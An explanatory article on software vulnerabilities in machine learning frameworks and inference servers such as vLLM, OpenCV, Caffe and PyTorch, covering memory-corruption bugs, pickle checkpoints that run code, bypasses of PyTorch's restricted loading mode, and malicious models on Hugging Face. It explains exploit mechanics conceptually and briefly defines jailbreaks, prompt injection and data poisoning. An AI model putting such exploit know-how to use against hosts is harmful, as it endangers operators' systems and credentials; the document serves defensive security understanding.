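# How software bugs in machine learning frameworks let attackers take over the computers that run them

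## The software around a model and how a bug in it gives control of the host

A trained machine learning model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and it does nothing until ordinary software loads them and computes with them. Developers usually build and run models with a framework, a library such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or Keras. To offer a model over a network, they add an inference server, a program such as vLLM, SGLang or NVIDIA Triton that keeps the model loaded and answers requests. All this software runs on a physical or virtual computer, called the host, and has the same kinds of bugs that programmers have been fixing in web servers and image viewers for decades. The most serious bugs allow remote code execution, which means that an attacker on another machine can make the host run code of their choosing. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about what the model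 has learned.

Attacks on model behaviour are a different danger, with a large research literature. In these attacks, the software runs correctly, but the model gives outputs that the attacker wants. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reviews the main forms. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input too slightly for people to notice, but a classifier then mislabels it, for example by labelling a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich. In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training data that can, for instance, make the model read a stop sign with a yellow square stuck on it as a speed limit sign. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model past its restrictions, and prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model processes for someone else. None of these attacks runs commands on the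 host unless developers have connected the model to a tool that can.

### From the network to the model and back

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes machine learning applications as three layers of software. The top layer is the application and its model, the middle layer is the framework, and the bottom layer is the libraries for tasks such as decoding images and sound. Developers who work on the top layer often never look at the other two, although frameworks in 2017 already had hundreds of thousands of lines of code. An inference server adds a component that receives requests over the network.

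Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a photograph and supplies the photograph's web address. If the chatbot runs on vLLM, an open-source server for language models, the request first reaches the API server process, according to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*. This process splits the text into tokens, the numbered fragments that a language model works on, and fetches the photograph. A decoder then unpacks the compressed image into pixel values. Much of this decoding happens in native code, meaning C or C++ compiled into machine instructions. Native code is fast, but it generally doesn't check automatically that a program writes only to memory it has reserved.

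The API server sends the prepared request through a message socket to the engine core, a second process that schedules requests and manages the stored intermediate results. The engine core passes the work to the GPU workers. Each GPU has one worker, which loads its share of the weights and runs the framework. The framework calls more native code to do the arithmetic. The output goes back through the engine core to the API server, which streams the answer to the user. This arrangement takes six processes on a machine with four GPUs, and 17 when running four copies of a model across eight GPUs.

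Operators commonly run the whole server in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and processes. The container still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host and every other container on it.

### Where outside data enters

The obvious entry point is the user's request, which carries text, media and numerical settings. The decoders process the media before the model computes anything. If a request can contain a web address, the sender also chooses what the server downloads. vLLM also has an option that lets requests read images and videos from directories on the server, which is marked as a security risk in Red Hat's documentation.

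Model files reach the framework by another route. An operator downloads a checkpoint, a file that stores a model's weights and sometimes settings or code, and the framework reads it at start-up, usually before the first user connects. The same Red Hat page lists an option to trust code that comes with a model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. According to vLLM's *Security* guide, the server also loads its own cache files without verifying their integrity, and some of them are in formats that can run code. Anyone who can write to the cache directory may therefore be able to run code in the server.

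The third entry point is the traffic between processes, especially between machines that share the work on one model. vLLM's developers describe all communication between nodes as insecure by default. Part of it relies on PyTorch's distributed features, which have no authorization, send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. PyTorch's developers left out authorization for speed and intend these features only for internal networks, so security depends on the network really being internal. An operator can expose these features to other networks without noticing. *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a vLLM service that listened on every network interface because of PyTorch's default, even if the operator had specified a private address.

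Management interfaces are the last of the four. Setting an API key for vLLM protects only certain groups of functions. Other functions on the same port work without the key, including ones that pause the server or replace the model's weights. An optional second interface, which uses the gRPC protocol, has neither authentication nor encryption. vLLM's developers advise operators to keep all internal ports behind a firewall, never to enable development mode in production, and to place the server behind a reverse proxy that forwards only requests for approved functions.

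### What control of one process gives an attacker

An operating system runs each process under a user account, which determines the files, devices and network connections the process may use. Code that an attacker runs inside a process has the same rights, so the attacker doesn't need a second bug to read whatever the process can read.

In an inference server, an attacker who controls the API server can read the prompts and answers that pass through it. Control of a GPU worker gives access to the model weights in its memory and to a GPU, which the attacker can use for other computations. The attacker can often get credentials too, because operators commonly pass them to programs as environment variables, which are named settings that a process receives when it starts. Typical examples of such credentials are tokens for downloading private models and keys to cloud storage.

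These credentials can spread further than an operator intends. To run on several machines, vLLM can use Ray, a system that distributes Python programs over a cluster. According to vLLM's guide, the main process then copies all its environment variables, except for a short list of exclusions, to the workers, where another process under the same user account may be able to read them. A storage key that an operator meant to keep only on the front-end machine is therefore copied to every GPU machine by default. vLLM's developers treat a Ray cluster as a single zone of trust, in line with Ray's security model, under which anyone who can connect to the cluster can run code on any machine in it.

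A bug can therefore give an attacker partial or full control of the host. An attacker who takes over a process in a container, under an account with few rights, can steal what that process handles but cannot yet read the rest of the machine. To go further, the attacker needs a second flaw or overly permissive settings. If the operator's most valuable assets are the model weights and cloud keys, however, the attacker may already be able to steal them from the first process.

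### The kinds of bug

Memory corruption happens when a program writes outside the memory it has reserved. For example, an image reader might reserve 1,024 bytes for a palette of 256 colours at four bytes each, then copy as many colours as the file's header declares. If the header declares 300, the last 176 bytes overwrite whatever lies next in memory. Xiao and colleagues found this kind of mistake in OpenCV, a widely used image library. The program usually crashes, but if the overwritten bytes include the address of the code it will run next, whoever made the image can influence which code runs. Programmers call the mistake a heap overflow when the reserved space is in the heap, the area from which a program takes memory as it runs.

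Deserialization turns stored or transmitted bytes back into objects in a running program. It is unsafe when the bytes can also specify actions. A file in pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, can make the loader call functions. For example, a harmless test file can print "hello" on the screen while it loads, before the program that opened it has used the object inside.

In code injection, a program treats text from outside as part of its own code. For example, a calculator might pass whatever the user types to Python for evaluation. It would return 4 for "2+2", but it would also run a command to display the date, or any other command the user typed. Smith and Ingram cite a real case in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. Its component for solving math problems passed text to Python's *exec* function.

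A path traversal bug lets an attacker use a file name to reach files outside the folder a server is meant to use. For example, a server might be meant to return pictures from a folder named "images". Two dots in a file path mean "one folder up", so unless the server checks for them, a request for "../notes.txt" returns a text file from the folder above. A bug that only lets an attacker read files can expose passwords. One that lets an attacker write files can be worse, since the attacker may be able to replace something that the host later runs.

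In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. For example, a user outside an office could give an image-fetching server the address of the office printer's status page, which the firewall hides from the internet but not from the server. On rented cloud machines, a more valuable target is the metadata service, an internal address where a virtual machine can get information about itself and, in many set-ups, temporary credentials. vLLM has a setting that limits downloads to named domains and another that stops it from following redirects, since a permitted site could otherwise redirect it to a forbidden one.

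A program with missing authentication never checks who is making a request, though it may handle the input correctly. If a model server has a page with a "restart" button and no password, anyone who can open the page can restart the model.

### Guessing addresses in memory

Memory corruption is harder to exploit than the palette example suggests, because an attacker who can overwrite an address still has to know which address to write. Operating systems make this difficult through address space layout randomization (ASLR), which places a program's main regions of memory at random positions each time it starts. Most current Linux distributions do this by default, according to Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)*. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, which delays the attacker and may alert the operator.

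*The Illusion of Randomness* (2024), a study of ASLR on Linux, Windows and macOS, measures the protection as entropy in bits. If a region can start at *n* positions and position *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

When all *n* positions are equally likely, this comes to log₂ *n*, so each additional bit doubles the number of possible positions. A 64-bit Intel system has 47 address bits for a program's own memory. The last 12 bits give the position within a 4-kilobyte page, and because the system moves only whole pages, at most 35 bits can vary. No operating system in the study reached that maximum. The researchers took 20 bits, about a million positions, as the level at which trying every position becomes practical.

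Linux did better than Windows and macOS, which randomize some regions only when the machine boots. But since kernel version 5.18, Linux has loaded large shared libraries at multiples of 2 megabytes instead of 4 kilobytes. That leaves 512 times fewer possible positions and reduces the entropy from 28 bits to 19, just under the study's threshold.

A leaked address can do more damage than low entropy. Systems pick a few random base addresses and lay out a group of objects from each, so objects in the same group stay a fixed or nearly fixed distance apart. An attacker who learns the address of one object can therefore find the others with far fewer guesses. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* gives an example from vLLM. When a user sent an invalid image, the server returned an error message that contained a heap address, which cut the number of guesses from 4 billion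 (32 bits) to about eight (3 bits).

ASLR is no help against unsafe deserialization or code injection. The attacker there names a function, and Python looks up its location.

### CVE, CVSS and the KEV catalogue

CVE-2026-22778 is a CVE identifier, the public name of one disclosed vulnerability. Software vendors, open-source projects and other authorised organisations assign these identifiers and write a short record for each. This one came through GitHub, where vLLM's developers publish their code. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published the record on 2 February 2026 and lists vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 as affected.

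Many records also carry a CVSS score, a rating of severity from 0 to 10. NVD had not given this flaw a score of its own, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) rates it 9.8 under version 3.1 of the system. The score follows mechanically from eight judgements:

| Question | Answer for this flaw | Value in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
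| What access rights does it need? | None | 0.85 |
| Does another person have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Does the damage cross into a separately controlled system? | No | Selects the version of the formula |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of availability | High | 0.56 |

The ease of the attack contributes 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89, and the damage contributes 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8 under the rules. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* page gives similar reasons for its "Critical" rating: the attacker needs no login and no help from a user, and gains full control of the affected system. The calculation doesn't include how many servers accept the kind of input that triggers the flaw, or whether anyone is attacking them.

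A CVE record shows only that someone has disclosed a flaw. A proof of concept is code that triggers the flaw on a test machine. In an attack in the wild, someone exploits the flaw on a real system without the owner's permission. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists flaws that have been exploited this way in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The tracking site behind 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in the catalogue in early December 2026.

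CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw in the agency's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. Scanning for vulnerable machines, security research, and published proofs of concept do not count as exploitation. Failed attempts do, including attacks on honeypots, the decoy machines that defenders set up to observe intruders. A listing is therefore good evidence that attackers have tried to use a flaw, but weaker evidence that they have done harm with it. An unlisted flaw may also have been exploited, because CISA can list only what someone has detected and reported.

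The catalogue now carries more weight in US government policy than the severity score. In June CISA (2026) issued a directive telling federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the rest. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS. They consider whether the system is publicly reachable, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate every step, and whether a successful attack would give partial or total control. Agencies have three days to fix flaws with the worst combinations of these factors. They must also look for signs of an earlier break-in, because a patch rarely removes an intruder who is already inside. The deadlines apply in every case from about 7 December 2026.

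CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities includes at least one flaw in machine learning software. On 23 November 2026, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*, CISA added a path traversal flaw in MONAI Label, a tool that helps clinicians and researchers annotate medical images. Under CISA's criteria, the listing means that someone had at least tried to use the flaw against a system outside the laboratory.

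## Crafted images against OpenCV and Caffe, 2016 to 2017

In 2016 and 2017, two research groups looked for bugs in the code that reads images and other files for machine learning programs. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) mostly wanted to make programs give wrong answers. Xiao and colleagues used an image to take over the computer running the program.

Stevens and colleagues at the University of Maryland posted their paper in January 2017. They assumed an attacker who can read a program's source code and supplies some of its inputs, while other people supply the rest. The attacker wants the program to produce wrong output without anyone noticing. Code execution would be the most powerful way to do this, but a bug that only changes a few numbers in memory may suit the attacker better because it is harder to detect.

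### Steered fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and recording the ones that make it fail. Stevens and colleagues used a fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which starts from a sample file, changes it repeatedly, and favours the versions that make the program run new parts of its code. AFL detects crashes but not wrong answers, so it does not record an error when a face detector misses a face but finishes normally.

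Steered fuzzing gets around this by turning the wrong answer into a crash. For OpenCV's face detector, the steps were:

1. Start with a photograph in which OpenCV finds a face.
2. Surround the file-reading code with a handler that catches invalid memory accesses and ends the program normally. AFL then ignores the many images that merely crash the parser.
3. Let crashes through again once the file has loaded. After the detection step, add a check that deliberately crashes the program if the detector has found no face.
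4. Run AFL without modifying it. It now reports altered photographs in which the detector misses the face.

After 10.1 million changes to a head-and-shoulders photograph, AFL produced a version that Google Photos displayed clearly but OpenCV rendered incorrectly and found no face in. The method produced such photographs in all five trials.

The detector's model worked correctly. It received a badly rendered picture and detected no face in it. The result resembles an evasion attack, but the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model's weights, because the fault is in the code that reads the image. The fix therefore belongs in that code rather than in retraining the model.

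Stevens and colleagues also tried a simple defence. They opened each image with a second library, the Python Image Library, and rejected any that it could not load. Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, only seven passed, or 0.22% (the paper misprints this as 0.0022%). The check did not catch the photographs that hid a face, because those were correctly formatted JPEG files.

### Seven bugs in four programs

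The researchers found seven bugs, some with AFL and one by reading source code. Besides OpenCV, they studied Malheur, which sorts reports on malicious software into families and uses the library libarchive to unpack compressed reports. The remaining bug was in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning.

| Program | Bug | Effect the researchers reported | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Memory freed twice | Code execution | CVE-2016-1516 |
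| OpenCV | Heap corruption from damaged image data | Crash | CVE-2016-1517 |
| OpenCV | Partial rendering of some JPEG files | Missed face | None |
| libarchive | Heap overflow | Code execution | CVE-2016-1541 |
| Malheur | Missing bounds check | Reports sorted into the wrong families | None |
| Malheur | Loss of numerical precision | None that the researchers could exploit | None |
| scikit-learn | Loss of numerical precision | Wrong predictions | None |

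Malheur stores the properties of all its reports in one table of numbers. Because of the missing bounds check, a crafted archive could overwrite parts of that table and change how the program sorted other people's reports. Stevens and colleagues switched off address randomization for this test, so a real attacker would probably have needed a second bug to learn where the table was.

The evidence for the libarchive flaw is the strongest of the seven. In *libarchive contains a heap-based buffer overflow due to improper input validation*, a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, Wassermann (2016) explains that a ZIP file could declare a false compressed size and so place an attacker's code on the heap. The code would run with the rights of whoever unzipped the file. Version 3.2.0 of libarchive fixed the flaw in May 2016.

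The OpenCV flaws are harder to judge. Stevens and colleagues listed CVE-2016-1516 as allowing code execution, but the cases they cited to show that such bugs can lead to remote attacks came from other image-processing software. Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-1516* (2017) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8 and lists code execution as possible. However, Mariš's report in Red Hat's bug tracker, *CVE-2016-1516 opencv* (2017), describes only a crash. Red Hat rated the impact low and closed the report without planning a fix.

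Researchers also disagreed about whether OpenCV's developers had confirmed the bugs. Stevens and colleagues wrote that the developers had acknowledged three by January 2016, but Xiao and colleagues wrote that they had confirmed none. In *opencv*, a bug report for the Linux distribution Debian, Bonaccorso (2017) complained that the people who had found the flaws were not answering requests to help identify them. OpenCV 3.3.1 fixed at least one of the bugs, CVE-2016-1517, according to GitHub's *GHSA-fffj-9qwg-qmh5* (2021).

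None of the bugs that only produced wrong answers received a CVE, and maintainers marked many of them "WONTFIX". Counts of CVEs in machine learning software therefore omit these bugs, which Stevens and colleagues were also looking for.

### Three frameworks and their dependencies

Xiao and colleagues, from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 and two American universities, published their paper in November 2017. They examined TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch, an older framework programmed in Lua. They measured the size of each and counted its dependencies, the outside packages it needs to work.

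| Framework | Lines of code | Dependencies | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 1.2.1 | Over 887,000 | 97 | Python modules |
| Caffe 1.0 | Over 127,000 | 137 | Linux libraries |
| Torch7 with OpenCV | Over 590,000 | 48 | Lua modules |

The dependency counts are not directly comparable, because a Python module and a Linux library can differ greatly in size. Still, a framework's own line count is a poor guide to how much software an attacker can reach. Caffe, for example, had the least code of its own, partly because it used libraries such as OpenCV and JasPer to read images.

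The team found several dozen flaws, 15 of which had CVE identifiers. All 15 were in dependencies, with 11 in OpenCV and one each in NumPy, Python's module for WAV sound files, JasPer and the image library OpenEXR. Reviewing Caffe's own code would therefore not have revealed any of the flaws that the paper lists for it.

The paper lists a threat for each CVE. Eight are crashes and four are denial of service, meaning here that the program hangs or uses up the machine's resources. Two are heap overflows and one is an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. The NumPy flaw is typical of the milder cases. A function that pads lists of numbers looped endlessly when given an empty list. The researchers triggered the loop with a crafted sound file, hanging a sample TensorFlow application that classifies city noises.

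Some of these labels probably understate the danger. The paper lists seven of the OpenCV flaws as crashes, but NVD's *CVE-2017-12606* describes one of them as a write outside the reserved memory, and NVD's *CVE-2017-12603* describes another as an invalid write. Vumetric's *Vulnerabilities > Opencv > Opencv*, a commercial listing of CVE records, has two more out-of-bounds writes and a buffer overflow among the seven. It takes time to find out whether such a write can do worse than crash the program. The Linux distribution Gentoo was undecided in December 2017. Its *OpenCV* (2017) names denial of service as the worst likely result but also warns of "other memory corruption attacks".

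### The BMP palette overflow

Xiao and colleagues used one overflow, in OpenCV's reader for BMP image files, to take control of a program. A BMP image with few colours can store a numbered list of them, called a palette, and record each pixel as a number from that list. Eight bits per pixel allow 2⁸ = 256 different numbers, so the palette never needs more than 256 entries.

OpenCV reserved exactly that much space, 1,024 bytes, but, as in the earlier palette example, copied as many entries as the file's header declared. If the header declares *n* entries and *n* is greater than 256, the copy runs past the end by

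4*n* − 1,024 bytes

A header that declares 257 entries causes an overrun of four bytes, and one that declares 320 causes an overrun of 256 bytes.

The same unchecked copy already appears in OpenCV code with an Intel copyright notice from 2000. Before copying, that version checks the image's width, height, bits per pixel and compression type. If the header declares zero colours, the code calculates the palette size from the bits per pixel, and the only check missing is for a number of colours that is too large.

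Programmers had made the same mistake outside machine learning. GNOME's *bmp* records a December 2015 fix to gdk-pixbuf, an image library for Linux desktops, that makes the library reject any palette larger than the number of bits per pixel allows. Pisar's *Fixed bug 4500* reports an equivalent flaw in SDL, a library for games. The same few lines of code would have protected OpenCV and every framework that used it to read BMP files.

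According to Xiao and colleagues, the overflow let them make arbitrary memory writes, changing whichever part of the program's memory they chose. They tested the attack on sample programs, including *cpp_classification*, an image-labeling program that comes with Caffe. When the program opened their crafted image, it started a remote shell, a command line that someone on another computer can use. The image reader processes the header before it decodes any pixels, so the picture's content made no difference.

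Xiao and colleagues demonstrated the attack only on sample programs, not on a working service. They did not report how often it succeeded or whether address randomization was on. They assumed that the application accepts files from users or a network. A program that reads images only from its own built-in camera is safer, although an attacker might tamper with the camera or imitate its messages to a server. But many online services accept pictures from strangers, and in 2026 a flaw in a media decoder exposed vLLM servers to a similar attack.

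### Changing an answer without controlling the host

Memory bugs can also change a classification directly. Xiao and colleagues described how an attacker could overwrite the stored result after the model has calculated it, or redirect the program so that it skips some of the model's steps or runs them out of order.

Their example of an overwrite is another flaw in the BMP reader. BMP files can store rows of pixels from the bottom up, so the reader calculates the address of the last row from the image's height and starts there. OpenCV did not check that the height was reasonable, so a bad value could put the starting address outside the image's memory. The reader would then write pixels over other data, possibly the classification result. OpenCV's developers added limits on the width, the height and the total number of pixels.

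The researchers presented this as a possibility and did not report carrying it out. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) slightly overstates their work by citing them as having demonstrated a buffer overflow that causes misclassification. It concludes that using one would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Kang Li, one of the researchers, later offered to show more in a talk on using software bugs to make image recognition return any result the attacker wants, according to an abstract on Tencent Cloud.

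Attackers could also exploit training data. Xiao and colleagues noticed that frameworks and desktop image viewers sometimes decode the same file differently, so someone checking a training set might see a normal picture while the model learns from a different one. Stevens and colleagues had already found such a difference between OpenCV and Google Photos, which makes the idea more plausible, but neither group tested it on a training set.

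### Fixing a flaw in a dependency

Stevens and colleagues asked who should be responsible for these bugs, for example whether Malheur's maintainers should have to worry about flaws in libarchive. In practice, a fix takes effect only after the library's developers write it, the framework or Linux distribution adopts the new version, and the operator installs it.

One of the 15 OpenCV CVEs, CVE-2017-14136, exists only because the developers' fix for another, CVE-2017-12597, was incomplete, according to Vulners' *Security update for opencv (important)* (2018), a copy of an advisory for the Linux distribution openSUSE. Fixes can also take years to reach users. Most of the OpenCV flaws became public in August 2017, but Debian's *DLA-2799-1 opencv* (2021) announced fixes for Debian 9 on 30 October 2021, more than four years later. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) later drew on a much larger set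 of 443 CVEs and 3,049 vulnerabilities from five open-source projects, including OpenCV and Caffe.

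## PyTorch checkpoints that run code when loaded

PyTorch saves checkpoints with pickle, whose files can make the loader call functions. For years, this meant that an attacker who could get someone to open a malicious checkpoint could take over the program without exploiting a mistake in PyTorch's code. Xiao and colleagues' attack through OpenCV's BMP reader, by contrast, depended on a mistake in the reader's code.

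### Pickle's stack machine

A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small machine inside Python's pickle module. The machine works on a stack, a pile of items in which each instruction adds to the top or takes from it. Most instructions only build ordinary values such as numbers, text and lists. However, as Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, explain, one kind of instruction imports a Python function or class by name, and another calls whatever function is on the stack. The harmless file mentioned earlier, which prints "hello" as it loads, needs five steps:

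| Step | Instruction | Stack afterwards, from the bottom up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import Python's *print* function | *print* |
| 2 | Add a piece of text | *print*, "hello" |
| 3 | Pack the text into a set of arguments | *print*, ("hello") |
| 4 | Call the function with those arguments | None |
| 5 | Stop and return the top item | Empty |

The word appears on the screen at step 4. The *print* function returns Python's empty value, None, so the loading program receives None instead of the model it expected. It may then report an error, but the function has already run. An attacker would follow the same steps with a function that runs operating system commands.

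Ordinary files need the same call instruction that harmful ones use. A Python class can define a `__reduce__` method that returns a function and the arguments for rebuilding an object. Pickle writes both into the file when it saves the object, and the machine calls the function with those arguments when it loads the file. In an example from Kellas and colleagues, a class for tensors (the arrays of numbers that models compute with) saves only the name of a weights file. The loader then calls a function that reads the weights from that file.

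The standard format for PyTorch checkpoints has been an uncompressed ZIP archive since version 1.6.0, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. The archive stores the weights as raw bytes in separate files, and a pickle file named *data.pkl* holds the instructions for assembling them into tensors. An attacker can therefore make a checkpoint of many gigabytes malicious by changing a few hundred bytes.

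### When a documented feature becomes a vulnerability

Python's developers designed pickle to work this way, and people have publicized the danger since at least 2011, according to Kellas and colleagues. The reference page for *torch.load*, the PyTorch function that opens checkpoints, includes the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source."

Engineers who load a checkpoint from their own training run take no more risk than they did by running the training program. The vulnerability appears when software passes strangers' files to the same loader, for example on a website that accepts uploaded models. Several inference servers had a similar flaw because they accepted pickled messages over network sockets.

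The warning is hard to follow because much of machine learning depends on using other people's models. Kellas and colleagues surveyed the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 and found that about 44.9% contained a pickle file. The repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most popular models.

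### The weights_only mode

PyTorch's developers added a restricted mode to *torch.load* in version 1.13, in late 2022. A programmer turns it on by setting the `weights_only` option to True. The function then uses a modified stack machine that imports nothing. When an instruction asks for a function or class by name, the machine checks the name against an allowlist of permitted items and stops with an error if it isn't there, so the "hello" file fails at step 1.

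The first allowlist, described in PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, contained basic Python types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, along with the PyTorch types a file of weights needs. Users can add other classes they trust.

For its first two years, the mode was off unless a programmer turned it on. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced that it would become the default, following warnings that had begun with version 2.4. As an example of the danger, the announcement cites an intern at ByteDance who reportedly attacked a large training cluster, partly by putting malicious code into model checkpoints. The developers made the mode the default in nightly test builds in November 2024, the date Kellas and colleagues give for the change. Most users got the new default when PyTorch (2025) released version 2.6 on 29 January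 2025.

The default applies only if the calling program leaves the option unset and doesn't supply its own pickle module. An operator can set one environment variable to restore the old default, or another to force the restricted mode on every call.

Some harmless models don't load in this mode. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, and 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that needed something outside the allowlist. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Flair, a library that finds names and other features in text, is among those affected. Its maintainers turned the restricted mode off in their loading function, so a user with the newest PyTorch still loads flair models without protection.

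When PyTorch blocks a file, its error message tells users they can open it by adding the missing items to the allowlist or by turning off the restricted loading mode. The message recommends either option only for files from a trusted source. Turning the mode off is simpler because users only have to change one word, but it lets the file call any function.

### Two flaws in the restricted mode

PyTorch's documentation described the restricted mode as safe, and for more than two years nobody publicly showed otherwise. Ji'an Zhou and Lishuo Song, security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, then found a way around it. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025) traces the flaw to TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model's program together with its weights. Even in restricted mode, *torch.load* accepted TorchScript files and passed them to a separate loader that the pickle allowlist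 did not control. Zhou and Song found several vulnerabilities in the TorchScript engine and used them to run code.

OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists the flaw as affecting version 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6.0 fixes it by preventing *torch.load* from opening TorchScript files in restricted mode. The same release made that mode the default, so no stable version had both the new default and this flaw. The people at risk had followed the security advice and turned the mode on in an older version. The public record appeared on 18 April 2025, eleven weeks after the fixed release.

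Zhou also found the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which is in the restricted stack machine itself. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) lists two missing checks. The machine let an instruction for filling dictionaries act on other kinds of object, and it did not compare the number of elements declared in a file with the amount of data in the archive. Either mistake could corrupt memory and possibly let an attacker run code. The second resembles the BMP palette bug, in which OpenCV used a number from the file's header without checking it.

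This time the new default gave no protection, because the flaw affected every release before 2.10.0. In October 2025, three months before the flaw became public, PyTorch's developers had warned that the restricted mode doesn't stop denial of service, that memory corruption might still be possible, and that a file could create unexpected objects that cause trouble later in the user's own code.

The CVSS scores, 9.3 for the first flaw and 8.8 for the second, are a poor way to compare them because they come from different versions of the scoring system and the scorers were inconsistent. Both attacks require someone to load the attacker's file, but the scorers said only the second needs another person to act. In the version 3.1 formula, changing that answer from no to yes lowers a score of 9.8 to 8.8.

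CISA's assessments in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) and MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) list no exploitation of either flaw. CISA made the second assessment three days after the record appeared, so it is weak evidence about later attacks.

### NVIDIA Merlin

A library can expose its users to pickle's security risks even if PyTorch works as documented. Transformers4Rec, part of NVIDIA's Merlin software, helps online shops and similar services recommend items based on a visitor's recent activity. One of its functions restores a training run from a checkpoint. Girnus (2025) reports in *CVE-2025-23298* that this function called *torch.load* without any safety setting.

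Girnus, who works for the security company Trend Micro's vulnerability research programme, the Zero Day Initiative, made a test checkpoint that ran a command as soon as the function opened it, before any weights had loaded. He writes that the processes that load checkpoints often have elevated privileges in production, and that an attacker could gain root access (full administrative control).

The attacker has to get a file to someone who uses the library, and cannot exploit the flaw by sending the library a request directly. Girnus considers automated systems especially exposed because they can fetch and load checkpoints without anyone looking at them. He demonstrated the flaw with his own file and did not report any attacks.

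The Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 22 May 2025, nearly four months after the release of PyTorch 2.6, and the advisory followed on 13 August. In that version of PyTorch, a call that leaves the option unset uses the restricted mode, but in older versions the same call accepts any pickle. A library that relies on the default therefore doesn't protect users who have an older version installed. NVIDIA's developers instead added their own loading function, which rebuilds only approved classes.

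### Malicious models on public hubs

Attackers upload harmful pickle files to model-sharing sites, though such files are rare. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, checked 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in isolation and records the system calls it makes. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 models they checked from that site.

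Ali and Case classed only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One opened a remote shell for the attacker. Its uploader presented it as a language model that would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes. None of the site's scanners detected it in the three days it was up, and it had 108 downloads. The other sent outside servers information about the machine, including its environment variables, where operators often keep credentials.

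The researchers continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 malicious models among another 224,164. They again described two as real-world malware. One of these two had 126 downloads when ModelShield detected it, less than an hour after upload. Download counts don't show how many people an attacker reached, because some downloads may come from automated tools and not everyone who downloads a model loads it.

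An earlier project, MalHug, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, or about one in 7,700. The higher rate in 2026 may reflect a real increase, but the two projects also used different methods. MalHug analyzed suspicious code without running it.

### How well scanners and restricted loaders work

A scanner inspects a model file and warns about suspicious content. Many scanners search the pickle for names on a denylist of dangerous functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and ModelScan both work this way. A restricted loader, such as the `weights_only` mode, instead refuses everything that isn't on its allowlist.

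PickleBall, the system that Kellas and colleagues built, is a restricted loader with a different allowlist for each machine learning library. It works out the list from the library's source code before anyone loads a model:

1. Start with the class of model that the library is supposed to load.
2. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, permit the function that the method returns, and add the types of its arguments to a queue.
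3. Otherwise, permit the class itself, and add its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
4. Repeat for each class in the queue until none remain.

The analysis produces two lists, one of items a file may import and a shorter one of items it may call. If a file contains any other import or call, PickleBall puts a placeholder in the model and raises an error only if code later tries to use it. Harmless models often contain leftover details from training that aren't needed to run them, so many still work with a few placeholders.

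Kellas and colleagues tested the approach on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. Ali and Case later ran more tools on the same collection. The table combines both teams' results, which were identical for ModelScan.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
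| PickleScan | Denylist | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelAudit | Denylist and other checks | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| ModelTracer | Watches the model load | 44 (52%) | 0 |
| ModelShield | Watches the model load and run | 47 (56%) | 0 |
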